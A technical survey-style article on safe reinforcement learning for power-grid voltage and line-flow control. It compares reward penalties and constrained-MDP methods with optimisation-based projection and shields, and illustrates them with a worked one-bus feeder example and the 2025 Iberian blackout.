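# Soft neural constraints and optimisation-based constraints for safe reinforcement learning in power systems

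## Grid limits, learned controllers and what counts as a guarantee

Safe reinforcement learning in power systems studies controllers that learn by trial and error how to run an electricity grid and must respect its physical limits. The controller is usually a neural network that reads measurements such as voltages and power flows, and sets equipment such as generators, batteries and the inverters that connect solar panels to the grid. Researchers keep it within limits mainly by training it to avoid violations, or by solving an optimisation problem that includes the limits to correct its actions before the equipment carries them out. Researchers using either approach write about safety guarantees, but they don't always mean the same thing by the term.

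### Voltage, line flow and reserve

A grid consists of buses, where lines, generators and loads meet, and the lines between them. Engineers express the voltage at a bus in per unit (p.u.), as a fraction of its rated value. In distribution networks, which carry power from substations to customers, a standard requirement is that the voltage at every bus stays within 5% of its rated value (Cui, Li and Zhang, *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, 2021). For example, a 110 V supply must stay between 104.5 and 115.5 V.

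Low voltage reduces a motor's torque in proportion to the square of the voltage ratio (U.S. Department of Energy, 2014), so a motor at 0.90 p.u. has 81% of its normal torque and may stall or fail to start. High voltage degrades or damages equipment, according to the American standards body ANSI (2020). It also causes protection systems to disconnect generators.

Disconnections of this kind brought down the grids of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The mechanism involved reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without delivering net energy. Injecting reactive power at a bus raises the voltage there, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when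 output fell, they absorbed less and voltage rose. Generators then tripped on overvoltage, which reduced absorption further. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* counts more than 2.5 GW of generation lost in roughly 78 seconds. Operators had connected only about 58% of their shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, and they switched these by hand, too slowly to connect the rest. The voltage margin was already thin because Spanish rules allowed transient voltages up to 435 kV (1.0875 p.u.) on the 400 kV network, and some generators had to stay connected only up to that same value. The harmonised European ceiling is 420 kV (1.05 p.u.).

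Transformers that change their voltage ratio mechanically are slow, while inverters can adjust reactive power within seconds and without wear, so voltage control runs on more than one timescale. *Two-Timescale Voltage Control in Distribution Grids Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) formulates the problem this way, with one group of devices set once per long interval and the inverters set in every short slot.

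The limit on a line's flow is mainly thermal. Current heats the conductor, which stretches and sags. Utilities derive a fixed rating from the wire's maximum operating temperature, assuming the worst weather (Idaho National Laboratory, 2024). Line loading is the flow divided by that rating, so a value above 1 means an overload. If the overload persists, protection or an operator disconnects the line, and its power shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload. Because heating takes time, a short overload can be tolerable. FERC's *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), a rule of the US federal energy regulator, provides for emergency ratings that apply for a specified, finite period and may allow for some loss of equipment life. Operators relieve lines over minutes to hours by changing which generators produce or by switching the network's connections.

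Reserve is generating capacity that operators hold back so that supply can rise quickly after a failure or a forecast error. Unlike an overvoltage or an overload, a reserve shortfall does no damage when it occurs. It causes harm only if a generator then fails, in which case supply drops below demand, the frequency falls, and automatic schemes disconnect customers to restore the balance. Those schemes worked as designed in Spain and Portugal but did not help, because they were designed for a lack of generation, not excess voltage. Operators call on reserve within seconds to minutes, but they must arrange it hours ahead, when they decide which generators to run.

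The benchmark suite *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reflects these differences. In one task, a transmission operator schedules 54 generators on a 118-bus network over 24 hours in half-hour steps, with line overloads and reserve shortfalls as separate safety costs. In another, an operator shifts flexible loads on a 33-bus distribution network, with voltage violations as the safety cost. A single count of "violations" across such tasks would combine events with very different consequences.

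### From power to voltage

The voltages on a grid follow from the power that enters and leaves at each bus. The power-flow equations state that power balances at every bus and that voltage changes along a line with the power the line carries, with a further term for what the line itself consumes. For a line from bus $i$ to bus $j$ with resistance $r$ and reactance $x$ (its opposition to alternating current beyond resistance), carrying active power $P$ and reactive power $Q$, the widely used DistFlow form reads

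$$V_j^2 = V_i^2 - 2(rP + xQ) + (r^2 + x^2)\,\ell, \qquad \ell = \frac{P^2+Q^2}{V_i^2}.$$

The squared current $\ell$ makes the system nonlinear. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *SAVER*, a study of voltage control with inverters, go through the usual simplification for a radial feeder, a tree-shaped network that hangs from one substation. They set $\ell$ to zero, which neglects line losses, and assume that all voltages are close to 1, so that the difference of two squared voltages is about twice the difference of the voltages. The drop along a line is then $rP + xQ$. Each bus in a tree has exactly one path to the substation, and the drops along that path add up to

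$$v = v_0 + Rp + Xq.$$

Here $v$ lists the bus voltages, $v_0$ is the voltage at the substation, and $p$ and $q$ are the net active and reactive power that each bus injects, with loads counted as negative. The entry of $R$ for two buses is the total resistance of the lines shared by their paths to the substation, and the entry of $X$ is the total reactance of those lines. If $v$ instead denotes squared voltage, the entries of both matrices are twice as large. Solar output makes $p$ positive and raises the voltage at its own bus and at every bus that shares lines with it. Absorbing reactive power makes $q$ negative and lowers the voltage.

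Researchers disagree about how far to trust the linear form. Chen and colleagues cite tests on real data to support using it to check voltage limits. Dong, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Successive Linearization for Optimal Voltage Control*, object that controllers built on one fixed linear model can produce infeasible settings, especially when local generation is large relative to demand. Both can be right about different feeders, but the objection matters because strong sun and light load, which create this imbalance, also push voltage towards its upper limit. The matrices $R$ and $X$ are a second source of error because they depend on the network's layout and line parameters, which many distribution utilities do not know exactly and have to estimate.

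### Learning a policy, and two ways to constrain it

Reinforcement learning trains a controller through a repeated loop. At time step $t$ the controller observes a state $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. The system moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward $r_t$. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, and training adjusts the policy's parameters to maximise the expected total

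$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. In the problem that Chen and colleagues pose, the state contains the voltage and active power at every bus, the action is the reactive power of each controllable inverter, and the aim is to keep both the voltage deviation and the use of reactive power small. Their controllers act every six seconds.

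A policy improves only by trying actions whose results are not yet known, and some of these results are bad. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason developers train grid controllers in simulators. The drawback is model mismatch, the difference between the simulated grid and the real one. Training on real equipment is rare, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) finds it mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management. The review also notes that limits on the action itself are easy to enforce, since a designer can cap reactive power at what an inverter can supply. Limits on voltages and line flows are harder to enforce because these quantities depend on the action through the nonlinear power-flow equations.

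A soft neural constraint discourages violations of grid limits through the training signal alone. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), for example, replaces hard limits on voltage and line current with a cost that combines the share of buses outside their voltage band and the share of overloaded lines. It multiplies this cost by a weight and adds it to the operating objective. Other methods adjust the weight during training, or state the limit as a bound on expected cost, which makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). After training, the network's output goes to the equipment, and nothing blocks an action that violates a limit.

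An optimisation-based constraint acts on the output, using a grid model to compute, correct or replace each action before it reaches the equipment. Projection picks the nearest action that the model predicts will be within limits. A shield rejects an action that fails a check and substitutes a fallback. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) uses a shield that simulates one step ahead and rejects any action that would push a line's loading above 1, while the policy itself learns without regard to limits. Such a shield may need only a simulation and a threshold, with no optimisation in the strict sense, but it belongs in the same family because it uses a grid model at run time to check whether an action can go through.

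In some algorithms, "projection" means correcting the policy's parameters during training. The trained network then runs with no check on its actions, so such a method is soft in the sense used here, despite the name.

Methods that combine soft and hard constraints are common. A designer can use a shield to correct actions at run time and also lower the reward whenever a correction is needed, so that the policy learns to need fewer corrections. Yu and colleagues go further and argue that a policy trained with this feedback no longer needs its shield in operation. Without the shield, however, the controller has only soft constraints, and its safety depends on how well it learned.

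### Four meanings of "guarantee"

The weakest of the promises in use concerns an average. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H} \gamma_c^h\, c(s_h,a_h)\Big] \le \xi,$$

where $c$ is the safety cost of a time step, $\gamma_c$ a discount factor, $H$ the last step of the episode and $\xi$ the budget. What the budget caps depends on $c$. If $c$ is 1 whenever any bus leaves its band, the undiscounted sum counts violating steps. If $c$ measures how far voltages lie outside the band, a long slight excursion can cost as much as a short severe one. The expectation also averages over days. Suppose a day has 288 five-minute steps and the budget is 2.88 violating steps, or 1%. A controller that breaks a limit in two or three steps every day meets this budget, and so does one that runs cleanly for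 99 days and violates throughout the hundredth. Su and colleagues accept averages for storage planning, load scheduling and limits that tolerate brief exceedance, but hold that most grid constraints have to be satisfied at every instant.

A designer may instead guarantee that limits hold with a stated probability. If each step has a 99% chance of staying within limits and violations are independent, the chance of a day without violations is $0.99^{288}$, about 5.5%. Real violations cluster in the same hours, so the true figure would be higher, but the per-step guarantee doesn't determine how much higher. Wachi and colleagues define a stronger version, the joint chance constraint, which bounds the probability that any step of the episode is unsafe. An average budget can also bound this probability, because the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violating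 steps. A budget of 0.01 steps per day would therefore guarantee at least a 99% chance of a day without violations, whereas the budget of 2.88 gives no such guarantee. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point for robots, explaining that a suitable constraint on cumulative cost can imply the probabilistic constraint but is not equivalent to it.

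A stricter guarantee is that limits hold at every step with probability 1. For a grid controller, the corrected action keeps the grid within limits if voltages follow the model in the program, the measurements are right, and at least one available action satisfies every limit. Each condition can fail separately. Switching a line changes $R$ and $X$, a passing cloud changes $p$ between measurement and action, and an inverter can run out of reactive power. Su and colleagues similarly note that the methods they list as guaranteeing hard constraints may satisfy them in theory but not in deployment.

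A stable closed-loop controller brings the system back towards its resting point after a disturbance instead of letting deviations grow or oscillate, but it does not necessarily keep voltage within limits. Cui and colleagues prove stability for learned inverter controllers whose response increases with voltage at a bounded slope. Their optimisation problem limits the control action and requires stability, but it only penalises voltage deviation in the objective and does not constrain it to the 5% band. For example, a deviation that starts at 0.12 p.u. and halves at every step is stable, but after one step it is still 0.06 p.u., which is outside the band. Conversely, meeting voltage limits in a power-flow model does not establish stability, because the model describes settled voltages and not the oscillations between them. The two aims can also conflict in practice. ENTSO-E's panel found that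 French and Spanish operators successfully damped oscillations shortly before the Iberian blackout, and that the measures they used raised the voltage, though it was still within the permitted range at that point.

These differences also affect how controllers should be tested. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of controllers for heating and cooling, recommends that developers report violations in the same terms as the guarantee they claim. A mean violation rate cannot confirm a guarantee that covers every step, and a voltage that returns smoothly to nominal may still have been outside the permitted band.

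### A one-bus feeder

A feeder with a single bus beyond the substation is enough to compare the methods numerically. $R$ and $X$ are then scalars. Let the substation voltage be $v_0 = 1.02$, with $R = 0.05$ and $X = 0.04$, all in per unit. Solar panels at the bus inject $p = 1$, net of any load. The upper voltage limit is 1.05, and the inverter can set its reactive power $q$ between $-0.6$ (absorbing) and $0.6$ (injecting).

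With $q = 0$ the linear relation gives

$$v = 1.02 + 0.05 \times 1 + 0.04 \times 0 = 1.07,$$

which is 0.02 above the limit. The full nonlinear equations for the same line give about 1.066, also a violation.

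## What theory promises for penalties and other soft constraints

### A fixed penalty in the reward

A designer can make a learned policy correct the overvoltage on the one-bus feeder by charging for it in the reward. Suppose reactive power costs $0.01q^2$, a stand-in for losses and use of the inverter. Bringing the voltage down from 1.07 to 1.05 takes $q=-0.5$ and costs 0.0025. With a linear penalty of weight $\kappa$, training minimises

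$$0.01q^2 + \kappa\,\max(0,\;v-1.05), \qquad v = 1.07 + 0.04q.$$

While the voltage is above the limit, the derivative of this sum with respect to $q$ is $0.02q + 0.04\kappa$, which is zero at $q=-2\kappa$. A weight of $\kappa=0.15$ therefore gives $q=-0.3$ and $v=1.058$. The policy stops there, still above the limit, because absorbing more reactive power would raise the rest of the sum by more than it would reduce the penalty. A weight of 0.25 gives $q=-0.5$, which meets the limit exactly and is the same setting that projection would give. Larger weights give the same $q$, because the penalty is zero once the limit is met.

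The threshold of 0.25 is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit, the rate at which operating cost would fall if the limit were relaxed. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) gives the general theorem that a linear penalty has the same solutions as the constrained problem if the penalty weight is at least the largest optimal multiplier. In practice the weight should be strictly larger, because in problems with less curvature than this one, a weight equal to the multiplier can make violating the limit as good as complying with it. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the result to policy training, with the penalty on expected cost.

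Squared penalties are smoother but never exact. On the feeder, a squared penalty of weight $\kappa$ leaves the voltage $0.02/(1+0.16\kappa)$ p.u. above the limit. This excess is 0.0012 p.u. at a weight of 100, which puts the voltage near 1.051 p.u., and 0.0001 p.u. at a weight of 1,000. No finite weight removes it, because the penalty's slope falls to zero at the limit while the operating cost still decreases as the voltage rises. *CSPO* (2026) notes that large weights also make training gradients noisier and can make the policy overly cautious.

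On a real grid, an action may look harmless now but make a later violation unavoidable. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with the viability kernel, the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure for ever. The feeder's inverter can lower the voltage by at most 0.024 p.u., so once solar injection exceeds 1.08, no setting meets the limit and no penalty can help. The paper proves that, within the kernel, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal controller avoids failure and achieves the highest return possible for a safe controller. This is a guarantee in the strict sense, because the limits hold at every step.

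The required penalty grows roughly as $\gamma^{-T_f}$, where $T_f$ is the longest delay between the moment failure becomes unavoidable and the failure itself. For a delay of 50 steps, this factor is 1.7 if $\gamma=0.99$ but 194 if $\gamma=0.9$, so a controller that discounts the future heavily may need a very large penalty. The proof also assumes that the system is deterministic, that $T_f$ is bounded and that the controller is exactly optimal. It therefore does not cover the randomness of solar output and demand, or the errors of a trained network.

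Common training algorithms such as soft actor-critic complicate the result further, because they add a reward bonus for keeping actions random. The optimal policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(q(s,a)/\alpha)$, where $q(s,a)$ is the action's long-run value and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. A finite penalty can therefore make an unsafe action very unlikely but never impossible. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in deterministic systems with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty brings this probability as close to zero as the designer wants. Above a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is also the one favoured in the constrained problem. A developer who relies on this result should therefore run the most likely action rather than sample from the policy. In the paper's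 experiments, a larger bonus kept the policy further from the constraints, which made it more robust to noise in its actions but slower to reach its goal.

### Budgets on expected cost

A fixed penalty leaves the designer to guess the weight. In a CMDP the designer sets a budget $d$ for the expected safety cost $J_c(\pi)$, and training finds the weight. The usual method works with the Lagrangian

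$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward. For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier,

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda + \beta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big),$$

so the penalty rises while the policy is over budget and falls when it is under.

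Suppose the feeder's cost is $v-1.05$, the budget is zero, and the policy responds perfectly to each multiplier. Starting from $\lambda=0$ with a step size $\beta$ of 5, successive policies hold the voltage at 1.070, 1.062, 1.057 and 1.054. The voltage approaches the limit from above, so every policy along the way violates it. With a step size of 20, the multiplier jumps to 0.4 and the inverter hits its own limit. The voltage drops to 1.046 for two rounds, rises to 1.0508, then falls to 1.0495 before it settles. Real training adds noise and an imperfect policy to these swings. Lagrangian methods did poorly on RL2Grid, a benchmark for transmission-grid control.

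Because the constrained problem is not convex, it was long unclear whether this procedure could recover the problem's optimal value, even with the best multiplier. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that it can, assuming bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which requires some policy to stay strictly under budget. For a neural network, the loss in value is proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is the network's largest error in reproducing the action probabilities of an arbitrary policy. At $\gamma=0.99$, this multiplies the error by 100. The convergence proof also assumes that the learning algorithm nearly maximises the Lagrangian in every round. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in use are too restrictive for the result to apply in full, because they output only the mean, and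 sometimes the variance, of an action.

Slater's condition also prevents the duality theorem from covering the most important voltage requirement, that there be no violations at all. The condition requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, but a cost that counts only violations is never negative, so no policy can go below a limit of zero. The penalty theorem of Massiani, Heim and colleagues does cover this case. Duality can also fail when the system is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example in which the transition probabilities are known only within a range and the best multiplier no longer recovers the optimal value. The discrepancy disappears when the probabilities are known exactly. This is a problem for grids, where the model normally doesn't match the real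 system.

Even with no duality gap, training with the optimal multiplier may not produce a policy that meets the constraint. In an example from Massiani, Heim and colleagues, one action is safe and the other earns a reward but leads to failure. The best policy within the risk limit takes the dangerous action 10% of the time. The only penalty that makes this policy optimal also makes both actions equally good, so always taking the dangerous action is optimal too. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, find the same problem in a patrol task. They propose to keep updating the multiplier after training and to give it to the policy as an extra input. They prove that the long-run average then meets its limit with probability 1, provided that a strictly feasible policy exists, rewards are bounded and measured averages are unbiased.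 A grid controller of this kind would become stricter after a run of violations, but it would not prevent the first ones.

Standard proofs for primal-dual training, which updates the policy and the multiplier together, cover a mixture that picks at random among all the policies from training. Such a mixture can meet a limit on average even when some of its policies violate it. On the feeder, for example, five policies that hold 1.046 and one that leaves 1.07 average exactly 1.05. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the final policy alone can come within $\epsilon$ of both the optimal reward and the budget. Their method adds a bonus for randomness and a term that damps the multiplier. With a good initial policy, it needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, so a tenfold smaller error takes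 about 3,000 times as many. Unlike many earlier results, the proof does not require every state to be a possible starting point. It covers policies stored as tables and log-linear policies whose features are expressive enough to keep the approximation error at the order of $\epsilon^4$, but not deep neural networks.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to stay within budget throughout training by correcting each change to the network's parameters. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give its bound for one update from a policy that is within budget:

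$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ limits how far the policy may move, and $\epsilon_c$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the extra term is about $1400\,\epsilon_c$. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound gives no information once $\epsilon_c$ passes 0.07.

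### What an average lets through

All these CMDP results, including the newest, concern expected cost. For voltage, Su and colleagues cite a study that uses

$$c = \sum_i \max\big(|v_i - 1| - 0.05,\;0\big),$$

the total excess over all buses. Suppose a single bus has an average budget of 0.001 p.u. per step. A policy can meet it with an excess of 0.05 p.u. in one step out of 50 and none in the rest, which is about six five-minute steps a day at 1.10 p.u., above the 1.0875 p.u. up to which some Spanish generators had to stay connected. The budget treats this policy like one that exceeds the limit by a harmless 0.001 p.u. all day.

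Discounting distorts the count further. With $\gamma=0.99$ and an episode that starts at midnight, a violation in the last five minutes of the day counts about 6% as much as one in the first five.

Designers can tighten the formulation by adding the accumulated cost to the state, so that the policy's actions can depend on the remaining budget. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves that an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget then keeps the total cost within it on every trajectory, not just on average. A zero budget would give the strict guarantee. However, training has to use a finite penalty, and the proof applies to the optimal policy.

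### Barrier-shaped rewards

A multiplier reacts only after the policy has gone over budget. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, blame this lag for overshoot and oscillation, and replace the multiplier with a charge that rises before the limit. With $g = J_c(\pi)-d$, the charge is

$$\varphi_\tau(g) = \begin{cases} -\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log(-g) & g \le -1/\tau^2,\\[2pt] \tau g - \tfrac1\tau\log\tfrac{1}{\tau^2} + \tfrac1\tau & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

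Inside the limit, the logarithmic penalty rises steeply as the margin shrinks. Beyond the limit, it becomes linear with slope $\tau$, so the penalty for a violating policy is large but finite. The gap to the constrained optimum is at most $m/\tau$ for $m$ constraints, plus a term for an exploration bonus added near the boundary.

Applying the barrier directly to the feeder's voltage, with $\tau=1000$ and no bonus, gives $q=-0.585$ and $v=1.0466$. This raises the operating cost from 0.0025 to 0.0034, an increase within the bound of 0.001. In return, the network could absorb up to 0.08 less reactive power before the voltage crossed the limit. An exact linear penalty leaves no such margin. However, the published method applies the barrier to the budget on expected cost, not to the voltage, so rare large excursions can still occur even with a margin in $g$.

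The word "barrier" also covers methods with different guarantees. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) sorts them by whether the function is used as a reward, a critic, a training loss or a filter on actions. This helps explain why Kushwaha and colleagues say a barrier-based method for emergency voltage control provides hard safety bounds, while Su and colleagues say barrier functions encourage compliance but don't guarantee it. Su and colleagues are right about a barrier in the reward, because nothing then stops an unsafe action at run time.

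### Learned cost critics

A cost critic is a second network that estimates the future safety cost of an action. For a policy $\pi$ it learns

$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[c(s,a) + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that the policy takes there. The critic lets training discourage an action whose harm comes later, such as discharging a battery that the feeder will need at dusk. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) penalises the excess of $Q_c$ over a threshold in each state separately. If an optimal policy and multipliers exist, a finite weight at least as large as the highest multiplier in any state makes the penalty exact. This is tighter than a single budget averaged over all starting states, but it still limits an expectation. The method also treats the network's output only as a first guess, which a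 second stage then corrects.

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, use a critic that comes closer to the strict guarantee. They compress all violations in a state into a number $s(x)$, which is 0 if every limit holds and approaches 1 as violations grow. The risk of a policy then follows

$$F^\pi(x) = s(x) + \gamma\,(1-s(x))\,\mathbb{E}\big[F^\pi(x')\big].$$

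If the system and the policy are both deterministic, $F^\pi(x)=0$ exactly when the policy never violates a limit from $x$ onwards. The training method compares the update direction that raises reward with the one that lowers risk, and removes the parts that conflict. With exact gradients, smooth objectives and a small enough step, each update provably raises reward and lowers risk until risk falls to a chosen level. On a simulated emergency-braking task, the policy stayed feasible from every tested state and came within 1.05% of the optimum on average.

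Learning $F^\pi$ accurately enough is hard. If violations count only as yes or no, $F^\pi$ equals $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. With $\gamma=0.99$ and five-minute steps, a state one day away from a violation has a value of about 0.055. A critic with an error of that size cannot distinguish a state that leads to an overvoltage a day later from one that is safe forever. The smooth approximation in the paper's practical method also gives safe states a small positive risk, so the method has to replace zero with a threshold.

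### From an optimal policy to a trained one

An exact penalty guarantees that the best possible policy respects the limit, but a policy that breaks the limit can score almost as well. At the exact weight of 0.25, setting $q=-0.45$ on the feeder gives a total of 0.002525, which is 1% worse than the optimum, but the voltage is 1.052. Raising the weight to 1 makes the same setting 61% worse than the optimum, which gives training a stronger signal but also makes the gradients noisier.

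Training also averages the objective over the states it visits. Suppose an excess of 0.03 p.u. occurs in one step out of 10,000 and the penalty weight is 1. The penalty adds 0.000003 to the average objective, about 0.1% of the feeder's operating cost, so fixing the excess barely improves the objective, and the algorithm has few examples to learn from.

The penalty has no effect in states that never occur in training. If solar injection never exceeded 1.00 during training, the network may keep absorbing 0.5 when injection reaches 1.05. The voltage would then rise to 1.0525, although the inverter could absorb the 0.5625 needed to stay within the limit. The theorem of Massiani, Heim and colleagues still holds, but it concerns a controller that is optimal in every viable state, which training hasn't produced. Kushwaha and Biron list the same difficulty as an open problem for learned Lyapunov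 functions, which certify stability, because a proof may no longer hold after approximation by a network or a change in the data.

### Where soft constraints have the advantage

Once training ends, a soft-constrained policy needs no grid model. This matters to distribution utilities that don't know their line parameters well, although the simulator used for training still needs a model or enough data. The policy also runs fast. A network with 100 measurements, two hidden layers of 256 units and 20 outputs needs about 96,000 multiplications, which an ordinary processor does in well under a millisecond.

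A policy trained with penalties can account for nonlinear physics without extra computation at run time. Under the feeder's full equations, absorbing about 0.42 brings the voltage to 1.05, whereas the linear model requires 0.5. A policy trained in a simulator with the full equations can learn the smaller value and save about 30% of the operating cost. Penalty training handles discrete choices, such as which line to switch, just as easily because it needs only the simulated outcome of each choice. Penalties can also do better than more elaborate methods. Massiani, Heim and colleagues cite a benchmark on simulated robot tasks in which penalty methods met the constraints and outperformed CPO.

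An average is also a more reasonable target for short line overloads and brief reserve shortfalls than for an overvoltage that trips protection at once, because expected cost is closer to the real damage in the first two cases.

A policy can also work with whatever sensors a feeder has, while a correction based on a grid model must first estimate the unmeasured voltages. However, the theorems above assume that the controller observes the full state. If two situations produce the same sensor readings but need different reactive power, a policy that reads only the current measurements treats them the same, whatever the penalty weight.

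## What theory promises for optimisation-based constraints

### Projection by a quadratic program

A policy trained with a penalty weight of 0.15 absorbs only 0.3 of reactive power on the one-bus feeder and leaves the voltage at 1.058. Projection corrects such a setting without retraining. With the linear voltage model, finding the permitted setting closest to the policy's proposal $q_\pi$ is a quadratic program:

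$$\min_{q}\ \|q-q_\pi\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \underline{v} \le v_0+Rp+Xq \le \overline{v}, \qquad \underline{q}\le q\le \overline{q}.$$

The bars mark the lower and upper limits on voltages and inverter settings. The objective is quadratic and every limit is linear in $q$. So if any setting meets all the limits, exactly one such setting is closest to the proposal, and standard solvers find it reliably.

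Line-flow limits enter the program in the same way. The usual linear model of a transmission network is $f = Hp$, where $H$ gives the flow that one unit of active power injected at a bus adds to each line. The program then has $p$ as an additional decision variable and $-\overline{f}\le Hp\le\overline{f}$ as an additional constraint. Switching a line changes $H$, so $H$ must match the current layout of the network.

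If the proposal breaks only one voltage limit, and the corrected setting breaks no other, the solution has a closed form. Let $e$ be the predicted excess at the bus and $x$ the row of $X$ for that bus, written as a column. Then

$$q = q_\pi - \frac{e}{\|x\|^2}\,x,$$

so each inverter moves in proportion to its influence on the bus. On the feeder $e=0.008$ and $x=0.04$, which gives a correction of 0.2. The result is $q=-0.5$ and $v=1.05$. Chen and colleagues note that several voltage limits can be active at once, in which case the controller has to solve the full program.

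Projection selects the closest setting, which is not always the cheapest. With two inverters, it relies more on the one with more influence on the voltage, even if using the other would cost less. The policy itself has to learn to account for such cost differences.

Any solution of the optimisation program satisfies the limits in the model, so even an untrained policy stays within them at every step, both during and after training. Soft constraints offer no comparable guarantee. The guarantee applies to the model, and it remains an open question whether the real grid also stays within its limits.

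### Errors in the model and the measurements

Suppose the feeder's true $X$ is 0.032 rather than the 0.04 used in the program. The program still returns $q=-0.5$ and predicts a voltage of 1.05, but the actual voltage is 1.054.

A designer who knows that $X$ lies between 0.032 and 0.04 can require the voltage limit to hold for every value in that range. The lowest value is the hardest case because it needs $q=-0.625$, and the inverter can only reach $-0.6$, which leaves the voltage at 1.0508. The program must therefore also cut solar output by 0.016, or 1.6%, to remove the remaining $0.05\times0.016=0.0008$. If $X$ is in fact 0.04, the owner of the panels loses this energy unnecessarily. Chen and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that $R$ and $X$ are known, and leave margins for model error to future work.

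Inaccurate or out-of-date measurements have the same effect. If the controller reads a solar injection of 0.98 when the true value is 1.00, it chooses $q=-0.475$ and the voltage settles at 1.051.

The linear model is also inaccurate even with the right parameters. Because it ignores line losses, it tends to predict voltages that are too high, which is safe at the upper limit but unsafe at the lower one. For example, if the bus draws a net load of 1.4 with no reactive power, the linear model predicts exactly 0.95, while the full equations give about 0.944. A program using the linear model would accept this setting even though the voltage is below the lower limit.

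Using the full equations removes the error but makes the problem non-convex. A solver may then stop at a setting that is not the closest one, or fail to find a permitted setting even when one exists.

### How slack softens a hard limit

When no setting meets every limit, the program has no solution and the controller has no action to apply. Designers often prevent this by adding a slack variable $\xi\ge0$, which lets the voltage exceed its limit at a price:

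$$\min_{q,\,\xi}\ (q-q_\pi)^2+\rho\,\xi \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1.07+0.04q\le1.05+\xi.$$

This is the same linear penalty as in the reward, but inside the optimisation program. For the proposal $q_\pi=-0.3$, a weight $\rho$ of 5 gives $q=-0.4$ and $v=1.054$, although the inverter could have met the limit. A weight of 10 is just enough to restore $q=-0.5$. The required weight grows with the size of the correction. For $q_\pi=0.6$, the worst proposal, a weight of 10 gives only $q=0.4$ and a voltage of 1.086, and meeting the limit requires a weight of 55.

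A squared slack, like a squared penalty in the reward, always leaves some excess. For $q_\pi=-0.3$, the excess is still 0.0005 at a weight of 10,000.

Slack in an optimisation program is still better controlled than a penalty in the reward, because the solver minimises the slack penalty at each step. It handles rare situations the same way as common ones, and a large penalty weight doesn't disturb training.

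*Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) describes a controller that avoids trading safety against staying close to the policy's proposed action. It first computes slack values that make the program solvable, then finds the action closest to the proposal. On the feeder, if the first step minimises the slack, the slack is zero whenever the inverter can meet the limit, so the limit stays hard. With $X=0.032$ and no way to cut solar output, the smallest slack is 0.0008.

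### How a policy learns behind a projection

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares two places to put the projection during training. In the first, the projection is part of the environment, so the simulator corrects each action the policy proposes and the learning algorithm needs no change. In the second, the projection is the last layer of the policy network, and training differentiates through it.

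Differentiating a quadratic program is possible because its solution satisfies a set of optimality equations, which show how the solution moves when the proposal moves. With one active limit, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial q_\pi}=I-\frac{xx^\top}{\|x\|^2}.$$

This matrix removes the part of the training signal that points straight at the limit and keeps the rest.

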